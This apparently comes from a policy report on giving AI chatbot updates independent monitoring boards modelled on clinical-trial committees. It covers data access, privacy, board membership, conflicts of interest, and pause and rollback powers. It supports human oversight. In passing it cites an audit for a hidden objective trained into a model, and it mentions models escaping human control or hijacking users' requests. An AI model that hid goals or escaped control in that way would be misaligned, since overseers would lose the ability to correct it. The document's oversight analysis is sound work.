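A board's right to request new analyses has a clear precedent in medical trials. FDA's 2024 draft guidance says a board may request analyses outside the trial's statistical plan, and FDA may later ask for the datasets behind each interim analysis. An AI board would also need a deadline for the company's answers, since one that takes six weeks would come too late to affect a four-week test.

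Whether an outside review succeeds can depend on fuller access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A monitoring board wouldn't usually look for hidden objectives, but it might need to know that a company had started rewarding its model for thumbs-up clicks.

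Access to unblinded data doesn't help the board if the company can edit the records before sending them. Following the ICH rule against exclusive control, the company could copy its assignment log to the reporting statistician every day. If the log is too sensitive to share outside the company, the company could instead send a hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later altered the file, its hash would change. A hash can't show that the file was accurate to begin with, so the statistician should sometimes trace a few results back to the original logs.

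### Seeing conversations without exposing users

Much of the evidence is in private conversations. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even after names are removed, timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them.

The simplest protection is to give the board only totals and hide any group below a minimum size. This works for common outcomes but can conceal the rarest and worst ones. In the earlier example, where an event doubled from 1 to 2 per million users, the board expected about 32 cases in one arm and 63 in the other. A rule that hid groups of fewer than 100 people would have hidden both counts.

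Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person by adding a random error to each count, so small groups don't have to be hidden. At a fairly protective setting, the error in one count averages about one case, so 32 and 63 would still look very different. But each additional question reveals a little more. By the simplest accounting, a board that wanted 1,000 overlapping counts with the same overall protection would get an average error of about 1,000 cases in each, so it would have to limit its questions to the outcomes that matter most.

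In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that analyzes what people talk about. An AI model summarizes each conversation without personal details, and the system groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few users. Staff might learn that many people are asking for help with divorce without reading what any of them wrote. A board could use a similar system to group the conversations from both arms together, then count how many in each group came from each version.

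Clio's developers acknowledge a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off," as quoted by Rao and colleagues. A new kind of delusion that affects 20 people may never form a group large enough to appear in Clio's results. Summaries of single conversations also can't show someone withdrawing from friends over three months. The summaries may leave out flattery if the model that writes them doesn't classify it as a problem.

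Secure rooms allow closer study. Approved analysts work on the data in a controlled system, and only results that pass a privacy check can leave. OpenAI and outside economists used one for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. They linked users to information about their jobs and reported only on groups of at least 100. In such a room, the reporting statistician could follow the same person, identified by a code, for months and look at rare cases. The main weakness is that the company usually decides which data go in, so the board would still need the assignment log to check that the data include everyone.

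The board would come closest to seeing what happened if members or clinicians could read whole conversations sampled from users who had consented. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may be especially likely to refuse, so the sample may underrepresent such users. The company should ask for consent before it assigns users to arms. If it asked afterward, people who liked the flattering version might agree more often, and the two samples would no longer be comparable.

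A board would need several of these methods. It could use totals to cover everyone, study rare events and long-term changes in a secure room, and read a few hundred conversations, with users' consent, to check whether the automated labels made sense.

### Permission and law

A company that shares data voluntarily can stop when the findings become inconvenient. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) recounts how social media companies did this to outside researchers. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ad targeting. In 2023, Twitter ended free academic access to its data feed and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

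Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. But the New York University team had collected its ad data from volunteers who installed a browser extension, so even users' consent didn't secure the researchers' access.

Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team and later worked on the European alternative, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets a national regulator require a very large platform or search engine to give approved researchers non-public data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and studying systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but it can't end the program on its own.

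Getting access to data through the law can be slow. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened its investigation about two years earlier. A company might release and replace several chatbot updates in that time.

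Article 40 also suits a monitoring board poorly. It covers a chatbot only if the service, or a part of it such as web search, counts as a very large platform or search engine. It serves researchers who will publish their findings, whereas a board needs confidential results during a test. Approved researchers could still act as a check on the board, since they might later find a harm that it missed or lacked the data to detect.

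As of November 2026, Belli thinks chatbot companies are roughly where social media companies were before these rules, testing their own products and asking the public to trust them. Chatbots are even harder for outsiders to study, because only the user and the company can see a conversation, while anyone can collect public posts from a social network.

Medical monitoring boards, like those for AI, usually have no legal right to data. They rely on a charter, which a drug company has a strong reason to honor because the FDA may distrust a trial whose monitoring broke down. An AI company's charter would need to create some of that pressure itself. It could require three months' notice before the company cuts off any data, and allow the board to announce that it has lost access. The company should also have to keep sending results from any test already under way, because the people in that test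 would still be using the new version.

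## Membership and conflict-of-interest rules

Even with good data, a monitoring board depends on its members to notice problems and speak up about them. Members have to know enough to interpret the results, and they shouldn't stand to gain or lose much from what they recommend. These requirements often conflict, because the people who know a field best have usually worked with the companies in it.

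### Who sits on a medical board

FDA's 2006 guidance notes that a board may have as few as three members. Major‐Pedersen and colleagues reviewed published advice before setting up their thyroid cancer board, and that advice recommends three to seven. Most members are doctors who specialize in the disease. At least one is a biostatistician, who votes, unlike the statistician who prepares the board's reports. The board for a very risky trial may also need a medical ethicist.

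The sponsor of a clinical trial generally appoints the board's members and often picks the chair, who should have served on other boards. Sponsors like small boards because they are easier to convene. But FDA suggests some overlap in members' expertise if the trial will last for years or the board will meet so often that some members will miss meetings.

FDA also suggests including someone who can speak for patients, such as a person with the disease or a close relative. This member generally shouldn't be in the trial, since a patient who has seen the interim results might stop taking the drug.

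Few members of clinical trial monitoring committees seem to have been trained for the role. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* draws on interviews with 22 members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. Only one had received training specifically for monitoring boards, and most had learned on the job. Many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive.

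### Who should sit on a chatbot's board

A board of seven could cover the main expertise needed to oversee a chatbot. Two members could be psychiatrists or clinical psychologists, at least one of whom treats teenagers. A statistician should have experience with interim analyses. A researcher who studies how people use technology (human-computer interaction) would know how a new voice or a change in notifications alters people's habits.

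The fifth member should have experience training large language models. This person could ask what the company had changed in its reward signals and judge whether the answer made sense. Before the GPT-4o update, someone with this background might have asked what would happen if the model learned from users' thumbs-up clicks.

The last two members could be users, perhaps someone who has relied heavily on a chatbot and the parent of a teenager who relies heavily on one. They would probably keep using the product, so the company should keep all members' accounts out of its tests.

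In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that a monitoring board's charter specify which disciplines must be represented for a meeting to be valid. If a chatbot's board required a clinician under such a rule, it could not dismiss a rise in delusions among users without a clinician present.

### Ties that can exclude a member

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a standard checklist for reporting trials, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on someone's professional judgment. A conflict is not evidence of wrongdoing, so the rules will sometimes exclude people who would have been fair.

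Under FDA's 2024 draft, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. They should also have no other role in the trial. FDA gives no dollar threshold, but NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, does. NIAID's *Identifying Potential Conflict of Interest for Individuals Serving on Advisory Committees* lists these among other examples:

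- owning more than $5,000 of stock in any one company whose study is under review
- receiving any payment from the commercial sponsor, including speaking fees
- working, paid or unpaid, for an organization that is involved in the study or whose products the result would greatly affect
- holding a patent on the product or a direct competitor
- having written a paper with the study's lead researcher in the past five years, or expecting to, even on another subject
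- being a plaintiff, defendant or expert witness in a lawsuit over the product or a competing one.

The same limits apply to a member's spouse, dependent children, close relatives and household. NHLBI, the heart institute that sponsored CAST, also counts the positions of a member's professional associates. The chair of VIGOR's board and his wife owned Merck stock that would have far exceeded NIAID's limit.

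Under a policy that NIAID (2015) adopted for its boards, the director of the relevant division decides whether a person with a tie on the list may serve, may not serve, or may only give expert comments without voting.

### When a conflict appears later

Members can acquire new conflicts after they are appointed, so NIAID requires them to declare conflicts before appointment and before each meeting, and to update their paperwork at least once a year. FDA's 2006 guidance adds that members should know about any minor conflict of a colleague that the sponsor has decided to tolerate, and whether a colleague serves on the monitoring board for a related or competing product.

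In its 2024 draft guidance, FDA recommends that the charter explain how a sponsor can remove members or disband the board, and how the sponsor will tell FDA why. A company that runs a chatbot has no such agency to tell, so its board's charter could limit removal to stated causes, such as a serious new conflict or repeated absence, and require the company to publish the reason. Otherwise the company could dismiss a member who criticized it and call it a routine change.

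### Evidence on ties and pressure

There is little direct evidence on whether financial ties change what monitoring boards recommend. Fernandes and colleagues found that articles commonly named the board's members but not their affiliations, so outsiders can rarely study the question.

Studies of other people in medical research give some indication of how financial ties might affect a monitoring board. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* reports that the odds of a positive result were 3.37 times as high when a trial's lead researchers had financial ties, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 7.9. Money may have biased the researchers, but companies may also have hired the leading researchers for their most promising drugs. Lead researchers also have much more control over a trial than its monitoring board does.

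2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, reports that 32.1% of ethics committee members surveyed in 2014 had ties to industry, down from 37.2% in 2005. The difference could be due to chance. The share who thought a colleague had not properly disclosed a financial conflict fell from 10.8% to 6.7%.

MDedge also reports that 8% of members thought a colleague's industry ties had biased the presentation of at least one study, down from 14%. When asked about the direction of bias, 8% reported a bias toward industry and 14% a bias against it. These are opinions about colleagues and may be wrong, but they suggest that screening only for bias toward industry would miss part of the problem.

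In the best-documented case of pressure on a monitoring board, the sponsor, NHLBI, pressured the Women's Health Initiative board. A form asking about members' stock holdings would not have revealed this.

### The best-informed experts have the most ties

The pool of specialists without ties can be very small. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Phase III Randomized Controlled Trials* (Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte, 2024) examined 25 trials of immune drugs for bladder, prostate and kidney cancer. Of 656 author entries, 528 (80.5%) involved payments from the makers of the drugs. These authors were not board members, but a sponsor looking for board members with expertise in those cancers would choose from much the same group.

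The four companies in the thyroid cancer study had difficulty finding independent members for their joint board because all of them had long worked with many of the leading experts in the field. In its 2024 draft, FDA warns that a narrow and rigid definition of independence may rule out the most knowledgeable researchers.

In AI, conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid for the board member who understands model training, because only a few companies train the largest models and most people who know how to do it work for one of them or recently did. Some researchers who study users also have ties to these companies. The MIT team that measured loneliness among ChatGPT users worked with OpenAI, and a co-author rule like NIAID's could bar them from reviewing a test led by their former collaborators.

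One solution is to let experts with conflicts of interest advise without voting. NIDCR, the NIH institute for dental research, allows its boards to bring in specialists on this basis. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how a reward signal works and leave before the board discussed the results. But the board would still have to judge, without the engineer's help, whether the company's account of a particular failure was believable.

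Another way to find independent members is to train new people. A trainee could observe one board before voting on another, which would also let newcomers into a rather closed group. It is probably easier to teach a trial statistician how a chatbot's A/B tests work than to find an AI engineer with no ties to the industry.

Most members of an AI board don't need to come from the AI industry, which eases the trade-off between expertise and independence. Many psychiatrists and trial statisticians have never taken money from an AI company. The board could require strict independence of them and accept an old, disclosed tie to an AI company in the one member who has trained models.

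### Rules for ties to AI companies

Medical rules cover most of the obvious ties, but AI companies offer researchers some things that have no close equivalent in a drug trial. The table gives one possible set of rules, and its time limits are judgment calls.

| Tie | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Shares and stock options | None in the company or a direct rival, except through diversified funds |
| Employment and consulting | None now or in the past two years |
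| Grants and computing credits | None to the member or the member's lab now or in the past two years |
| Special access to models or data | Only on terms that other researchers can get, with no cutoff while the member serves |
| Future employment | No job at the company for a year after leaving the board |
| Work for rivals | None while serving |
| Promises not to criticize the company | The company cancels them in writing before the appointment |

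A $5,000 limit works for stock with a public price. Shares in a private AI company are harder to value, and a former employee may own millions of dollars' worth that are hard to sell, so a ban is simpler. The exception for diversified funds matters because someone with $200,000 in a US index fund could easily own more than $5,000 of Google's parent company without having chosen to.

Computing credits let researchers use a company's models or machines for free. To a small university lab, they may be worth far more than a speaking fee, and the company can stop renewing them without explanation. The same is true of early access to a model. A researcher whose next three papers depend on that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company pays them nothing.

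The prospect of a job at the company may be the strongest influence on a member, since AI companies can pay several times a professor's salary. NIAID's list of conflicts includes expected co-authorship but not an expected job. Its general clause would probably cover one, since it includes anything that would make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality. A member who starts talking to the company about a job should tell the chair and stop seeing the results. Banning members from working for the company for a year after they leave the board would deter some good candidates, particularly younger ones.

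Ties to rivals are hard to avoid because AI companies invest in one another. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A professor with a Google grant is therefore funded by a company that invests in Anthropic and competes with OpenAI. If a charter excluded everyone with an indirect tie, hardly anyone in the field could serve, so it might exclude candidates only for direct ties and require members to disclose indirect ones.

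Members would have to keep interim results confidential, which is different from promising never to criticize the company. In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from non-disparagement promises, after news reports that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. A board member still bound by such a promise couldn't safely tell the public that the company had ignored the board. The board's confidentiality agreement should cover specific information, such as users' data and unreleased features, and define when the duty ends.

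### Strong opinions about AI

The FDA considers people with strong, known views on a trial's treatments usually unsuitable for the trial's monitoring board, because they may have an "intellectual conflict of interest." On a chatbot's board, this standard might exclude both a researcher who has built a career on the claim that AI companions cure loneliness and one who has campaigned to ban them. Either might explain away results that a neutral person would take seriously.

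Excluding everyone with a strong opinion about AI would be a mistake. Many people who understand the subject think companies are moving recklessly, and many others think the fears are overblown, so a board without such people would have few members who had thought about the issue. FDA is concerned with views about the treatments being compared, and someone can believe AI development should slow down while having no idea whether a particular update makes users lonelier.

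Before seeing any data, each candidate could write down what result would persuade them to recommend a pause and what result would persuade them to let the update continue. A candidate who can't name both results has probably already decided. The company shouldn't be the only judge of the answers, because it will notice its critics' biases more easily than its supporters'.

Under a rule like NIAID's, a psychiatrist who has testified against OpenAI over a user's suicide couldn't serve on the monitoring board for ChatGPT or a competing chatbot, and neither could a bereaved parent who is suing. Barring them from voting membership seems right, but it excludes some of the people who know most about the worst cases. The board could still invite them to describe what they have seen.

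### Pay and legal protection

Board members usually receive a fee and travel expenses from the sponsor. FDA accepts no other payments from the sponsor, and a large enough fee could itself create a conflict of interest. According to Columbia University's *Scientific Advisory Boards and DSMBs*, the university's conflict-of-interest committee reviews outside pay above $5,000 a year if it relates to a professor's research, but university staff can approve up to $25,000 a year for service on a monitoring board without a full committee review.

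Pay for serving on a chatbot's board might exceed that. Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, paid members of its former AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. At that rate, a member would earn $15,000 a year for attending two meetings or $65,000 for attending monthly meetings, an amount many academics would be reluctant to lose.

The fee also lasts longer than in most trials, because a trial's board disbands when the trial ends, while a standing board for a product could continue for as long as the product does. Members who wanted another term would have a reason to please whoever renewed it. A single fixed term of perhaps three years, with a flat annual fee, would remove that incentive. Members' terms should end in different years so that the whole board doesn't leave at once.

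Members also worry about being sued. Ellenberg writes that colleagues have consulted on such cases, but all of them ended in confidential settlements, so it is hard to know how large the risk is. Several NIH institutes provide liability coverage for their boards. Drug companies often agree to indemnify members, meaning the company pays their legal costs, but the company's lawyers have a first duty to defend the company.

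That would be a serious weakness if a family sued over a suicide during a chatbot test. The company might want to argue that it had relied on the board, and the members that the company had withheld data. Ellenberg prefers that members buy their own insurance and recover the cost through their fees, although insurers have little information to price it with. Until such policies exist, an AI company could at least agree to pay for lawyers the members choose.

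### Who appoints and pays the board

The company could appoint and fund its own board, as most drug companies do. It could do this at once, without a new law or a deal with its competitors. The risk is capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. Even without bribing anyone, the company could pick agreeable people and cut the budget of a board that proved troublesome. To limit this risk, it could pay several years' funding into a trust in advance, as Meta has done for its Oversight Board.

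A company can also choose board members badly without meaning to. In 2019 Google set up an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees and others objected to some of its members. Google might have avoided this by asking more people about the candidates first.

Several companies could instead share and jointly fund a pool of members. In the thyroid cancer study, a contractor ran the board's meetings and passed on the fees so that no single drug company controlled the process. Major‐Pedersen and colleagues write that, in hindsight, the companies could also have let the contractor or a professional body such as the American Thyroid Association find the members.

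The companies also agreed on how to share a warning without exposing a rival's data. If the board found a danger, its chair would tell all four companies that the problem affected "one or more" of the drugs, and would speak separately to the company responsible. An AI pool could use the same method to warn every company that a training technique was making at least one chatbot encourage delusions.

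A pool dilutes the influence of any one company, but all the companies would prefer a board that seldom delays a launch. The contractor would want the companies to renew its contract, and a company that disliked the board's advice could leave the pool. Board members would also see several rivals' unreleased products, so a leak would do more damage. Companies could reduce some of these risks by committing their money for several years, regardless of what the board recommends.

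The third possibility is for a public body to choose and pay the members, perhaps with money from a levy on AI companies. Some people have proposed public appointment for drug trials, but Ellenberg doubts that one organization could find suitable experts for every trial the industry runs. She suggests that the FDA could instead vet the members a company proposes and reject those with conflicts, though the agency would need considerably more staff. Her objection to public appointment is weaker for AI, because only a handful of chatbots are very widely used.

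Public appointment would protect members from the company but expose them to politics. A government might choose people lenient toward a national champion, or press the board to object to a chatbot's political answers in the name of safety. Officials may also hope to work for the companies later. And a public body can interfere with its own board, as NHLBI did.

The most practical arrangement for now is probably a jointly funded pool of board members whom the companies don't choose. Professional societies in psychiatry and statistics could nominate people, and a company could reject a nominee only for a specific conflict of interest. This would need no new law. The societies would have to disclose any money they take from AI companies, since a company that couldn't choose board members might try to influence the societies that nominate them.

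## Authority to pause or roll back

An independent board with good data can achieve little if the company is free to ignore it. In almost all cases, a medical monitoring board can only advise that a trial stop, not order it. According to FDA's 2006 guidance, the agency will rarely, if ever, tell the sponsor which decision to make. The board remains advisory in FDA's 2024 draft guidance, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

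### Why sponsors listen

The board's advice influences the sponsor mostly because other people can use it to put pressure on the sponsor. A sponsor that rejects a recommendation based on a stopping boundary in the charter has to explain why it is abandoning a rule it accepted before anyone had results. FDA may also have asked to see the charter before the first interim analysis. In some trials the sponsor has delegated the decision to a steering committee that includes investigators and outside experts, so its own managers can't quietly reject the advice.

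An ethics committee can suspend a trial at its own hospital even if the sponsor won't stop it. Investigators have to tell the committee about significant new information, which may include a monitoring board's recommendation. A sponsor that ignored the recommendation could therefore lose hospitals from the trial.

Sponsors also have to consider lawyers and the press. If a patient dies after the sponsor has rejected a written warning, the family's lawyers will want the warning as evidence. Doctors may also hesitate to enroll patients in the company's next trial.

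The strongest pressure on a sponsor to follow its board's advice comes from FDA. If a board recommends a change because of serious harm, the sponsor must investigate whether the finding is reportable. If the sponsor concludes that the drug caused unexpected serious harm, it must tell FDA and every investigator. FDA recommends that sponsors also report a board's safety recommendations about milder harms. A sponsor that rejects its board's advice may therefore soon have to defend the decision to an agency that can stop the trial.

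### The clinical hold

The FDA can delay a planned drug trial or suspend one under way by issuing a clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the rules in *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (21 CFR 312.42, 2010). During a hold, no new patients may start the drug. Patients already taking it should stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

FDA can put a trial on hold at any stage if patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury." It can also do this if the investigators are unqualified, if the information they received about the drug is misleading, or if the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risks. It can put a later-stage trial on hold if the plan clearly can't answer the trial's question. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives an example relevant to chatbot updates: a trial that gives everyone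 a drug with a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions at the same time, without considering staggered doses.

FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a clinical hold, but it can skip this step if patients face immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial can't resume until FDA allows it, though the sponsor can appeal.

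The FDA can stop a trial in an afternoon, but restarting it may take months. An AI board without such an agency behind it would have to get any power to stop an update from its agreement with the company.

### What a rollback involves

A chatbot's model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the company loads onto many servers. Software called a router sends each user's message to a server running a particular version of the model. To roll back an update, engineers load the earlier weights onto more servers and gradually route more messages to those servers, while watching for crashes and delays. Sending all messages to the old version at once would overload the few servers still running it.

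This is why a rollback can take a day even when the old version is ready to run. If engineers converted 5% of the servers each hour, they would need 20 hours. According to a post by Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours and reached free users before paying users.

Engineers also have to restore the matching system prompt, since instructions written for one version may work badly with another. Memory is harder to restore. Suppose a flattering chatbot has saved a note that a user is a misunderstood genius. The earlier version will still read that note, along with the flattering replies in any old conversation the user reopens. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company could set aside all notes saved during the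 test, but the chatbot would then lose things users wanted it to remember.

Other companies' products may also depend on the new version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises AI developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance. A crisis service, for example, might switch to an earlier model, to ordinary software or to human staff.

### When the old version can't come back

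Once a company has published its model's weights, it can change its own app but can't recall the copies, so anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running them. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

An update may also combine a harmful change with a useful one. If the new version flatters users but also fixes a security hole, a full rollback reopens the hole. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it kept a somewhat sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it had improved at science and coding. Companies can reduce the problem by releasing security fixes separately, but they can't easily remove one trait from a model whose training mixed several changes.

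The company may also no longer be able to run the old version. It may have deleted that version, given its servers to another product, or moved to chips that the old software doesn't support. A charter could require the company to keep the previous version working, with enough spare capacity to serve everyone, until the board has finished its review. Keeping a holdback group of 1% of users on the old version would show that it still runs, but that group's servers could handle only a hundredth of the traffic.

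Even when reverting is easy, the company has to know which change to revert. In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its work had deteriorated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three unrelated changes, each affecting different users at different times, and that the underlying model had not changed.

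One of the three problems was a new default setting that made the model reason less before answering. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the change to March 4. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. When users complained, Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find and change. It restored the old default on April 7, nearly five weeks after the change, and had fixed all three by April 20.

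### A quarterly board is too slow

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Edit a system prompt or switch off a feature | Minutes to hours |
| Release an update to everyone | One or two days at the fastest |
| Return everyone to the earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Find out which change caused a problem | Hours to several weeks |
| Wait for the next quarterly board meeting | 45 days on average, 90 at worst |

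If a company releases an update over two days, a board that meets quarterly has about a 1 in 45 chance of meeting during the release. Short drug trials can also end before a board meets. For dangerous short trials, FDA's 2006 guidance suggests special arrangements for informing and convening the board quickly, and it accepts telephone meetings for urgent matters.

A board monitoring a chatbot could review slow harms, such as loneliness, at its quarterly meetings, since a few more days matter little. For faster harms, it would need an emergency procedure that also works on nights and weekends.

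### Published plans for pausing AI

O'Brien and colleagues cite medical monitoring boards as an example of shared authority to shut something down. They describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused COVID-19 trials after participants fell ill. In their account, the sponsor reports the illness to the FDA and the board, and the trial pauses if either the board or the company finds it concerning. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials.

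This account overstates the boards' usual power, since under FDA's guidance a sponsor could almost always refuse to pause. But companies did pause in these cases, and letting one worried party stop a trial for a few days is a good principle for AI. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line halt it. Amazon has adapted the idea so that customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

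*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a more detailed pause procedure for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff could halt a model's training through a designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt to internal safety teams within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project's board would make the final decision, and resuming training would take a supermajority vote.

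*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes both an oversight board for advanced systems that companies use internally and emergency plans agreed with governments.

All three proposals address catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons or models escaping human control, rather than updates that make a consumer chatbot more flattering. O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measures would work against harms that build up gradually across society. The supermajority rule is also a poor fit for chatbots, because a company can usually undo a mistaken restart within a day. Letting a junior person start a short pause that only senior people can prolong would still suit them.

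### The harm of going back

A rollback, unlike a pause, takes away something users may have come to rely on, as Replika's users did. The board should therefore need less evidence to order a pause than to order a rollback.

The invented rollout of a warmer personality illustrates the trade-off. It caused about 98 extra crises per million users in a month, or roughly three a day. If suddenly withdrawing it would push 20 people per million into crisis, an immediate rollback would do less harm than leaving the update in place for a week, but more than waiting two days for a reliable fix.

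If the company instead moved users back evenly over ten days, those still waiting would suffer about 16 extra crises per million. The slower method would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 16 of the 20 crises that a sudden withdrawal would cause.

Nobody could know these numbers precisely during an emergency. But people take time to become attached to an update, so withdrawing it after three days will usually hurt fewer people than withdrawing it after a year. Delay therefore does harm both by exposing more people to the update and by making it harder to withdraw.

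When FDA places a clinical hold on a drug trial, it can let patients stay on the drug if stopping would endanger them. A company could make a similar exception by giving its heaviest users more notice before a pause or rollback, though some of them may be the people the update is hurting most.

### Four grades of power

A charter could give the board one of four powers.

- **Advice.** The board recommends and the company decides, as in most drug trials.
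- **Advice with a public response.** The company can refuse but must publish its reasons by a deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but need not accept.
- **A temporary pause.** A few members can stop an update from spreading for 48 hours. The pause then lapses unless the full board confirms it, for two weeks at most.
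- **A binding rollback.** The board can order the company to return users to the earlier version.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A company with 300 million users is testing a more encouraging chatbot on 5 million randomly chosen users and comparing them with another 5 million on the old version. It plans to give the new version to everyone at 6 p.m. on Saturday. The board is watching for cases in which the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking psychiatric medication and the person reports having stopped. After three days, clinicians who don't know which version each person used have confirmed 24 cases with the new version and 9 with the old.

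The latest case arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday (hour 0) and raises the e-value, the running total from the betting test, to 26, above the limit of 20. By hour 4, the reporting statistician has checked that the two groups are complete. Three board members meet by video at hour 8 and decide at hour 10 that the update should stop.

The company's managers think the result is a fluke. This assumption matters because managers who agreed with the board would stop the update under any of the four arrangements.

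| Hour | Advice | Public response | Temporary pause | Binding rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Board recommends a rollback | Same, with a reply due in 24 hours | Board stops the expansion | Board orders a rollback |
| 24 | Everyone gets the update | Everyone gets the update | 5 million users still have it | Rollback is over half done |
| 34 | Managers have not met | Company gives in and starts a rollback | No change | Rollback is complete |
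| 58 | No change | Rollback is complete | Full board confirms the pause | No change |
| 72 | Managers meet and start a rollback | No change | No change | No change |
| 96 | Rollback is complete | No change | Pause continues | No change |
| **Extra cases by hour 96** | **755** | **280** | **20** | **5** |

The totals are calculated as if the early figures were accurate. The new version had 15 more cases than the old one among 5 million people over three days, or one extra case per million users per day. Each rollback takes 24 hours and moves users back at a steady rate.

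The temporary pause matters most in practice because it prevents the Saturday expansion. The duty to respond helps only because this company would rather give in than publish a refusal. If the company were willing to refuse in public, the total could be as high as with advice alone.

A binding rollback prevents only 15 more cases than the pause over the four days. It also takes the new version away from 5 million people based on 33 cases. If the sudden withdrawal seriously harmed more than three people per million, it would do more harm than it prevented. The case for a rollback would get stronger during a two-week pause, because the new version would keep causing about five extra cases a day. The full board should use that time to decide whether to recommend one.

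The pause would be useless if the company had already released the update to everyone, so the charter would also have to require enough time between rollout stages for a warning to appear.

The best first version would probably let the board order a temporary pause and require the company to respond publicly to any rollback the board recommends. The board could then act before harm spreads, while the engineers, who know what else a rollback would undo, would choose the remedy. A company could wait for the pause to expire and then continue, but it would have to defend that decision publicly. Letting boards order rollbacks would go further than medicine normally does, and it would be easier to justify once boards had shown that they rarely raise false alarms.

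### Pauses that start automatically

In the invented case, the board had 14 hours to spare. If the warning had come two hours before the expansion, 300 million people would have received the update before three members could meet. An automatic trigger could have stopped the expansion as soon as the e-value passed 20.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses where people would be too slow, and human judgment where thresholds might miss something. They also suggest higher thresholds for more drastic measures. For a chatbot, an automatic trigger might stop the next stage of a rollout but never start a rollback. Each outcome that has a trigger adds to the risk of a false alarm, so the charter should set triggers for only a few severe harms.

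Faulty data can also set off a trigger. If the software that labels conversations starts counting jokes about medication as harmful, the e-value may rise without anyone being harmed. Someone should check the cases within a day, and the pause should end if they were mislabeled.

### Finding a quorum on a Saturday night

Suppose a board has seven members, and on a given evening each has a 60% chance of being reachable within a few hours. If their availability is independent, there is about a 90% chance of reaching at least three members, but only a 42% chance of reaching at least five. An emergency quorum of three is therefore realistic, and a larger group can confirm the pause later. The three should include a clinician and a statistician, so each of those two needs a deputy.

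Practice would help. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US government's system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes. A chatbot's board could hold an unannounced drill twice a year, and the company should have to show that its staff can carry out a pause at night.

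The company's staff should never have to wait for the board before shutting down a model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. The head of the duty team shuts it down without waking the chief executive, because the company's emergency plan already allows it. The board's power should add to the staff's authority, since an employee who sees an obvious danger will nearly always act faster than an outside committee.

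### Appeals and the cost of a wrong stop

A company should be able to appeal a pause, especially if it thinks the data are wrong. A small panel of former board members and engineers with no stake in the product could hear the appeal. The pause would stay in force during the appeal, as a clinical hold does, but the panel would need to rule within days. If it took the 30 days that the FDA allows itself, a two-week pause would expire before the ruling.

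A mistaken pause or rollback can be expensive, because the company may lose subscribers to a rival and business customers may have built products around the new version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into service contracts, so that a company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it promised to keep it available. The same exceptions could cover pauses ordered by the monitoring board.

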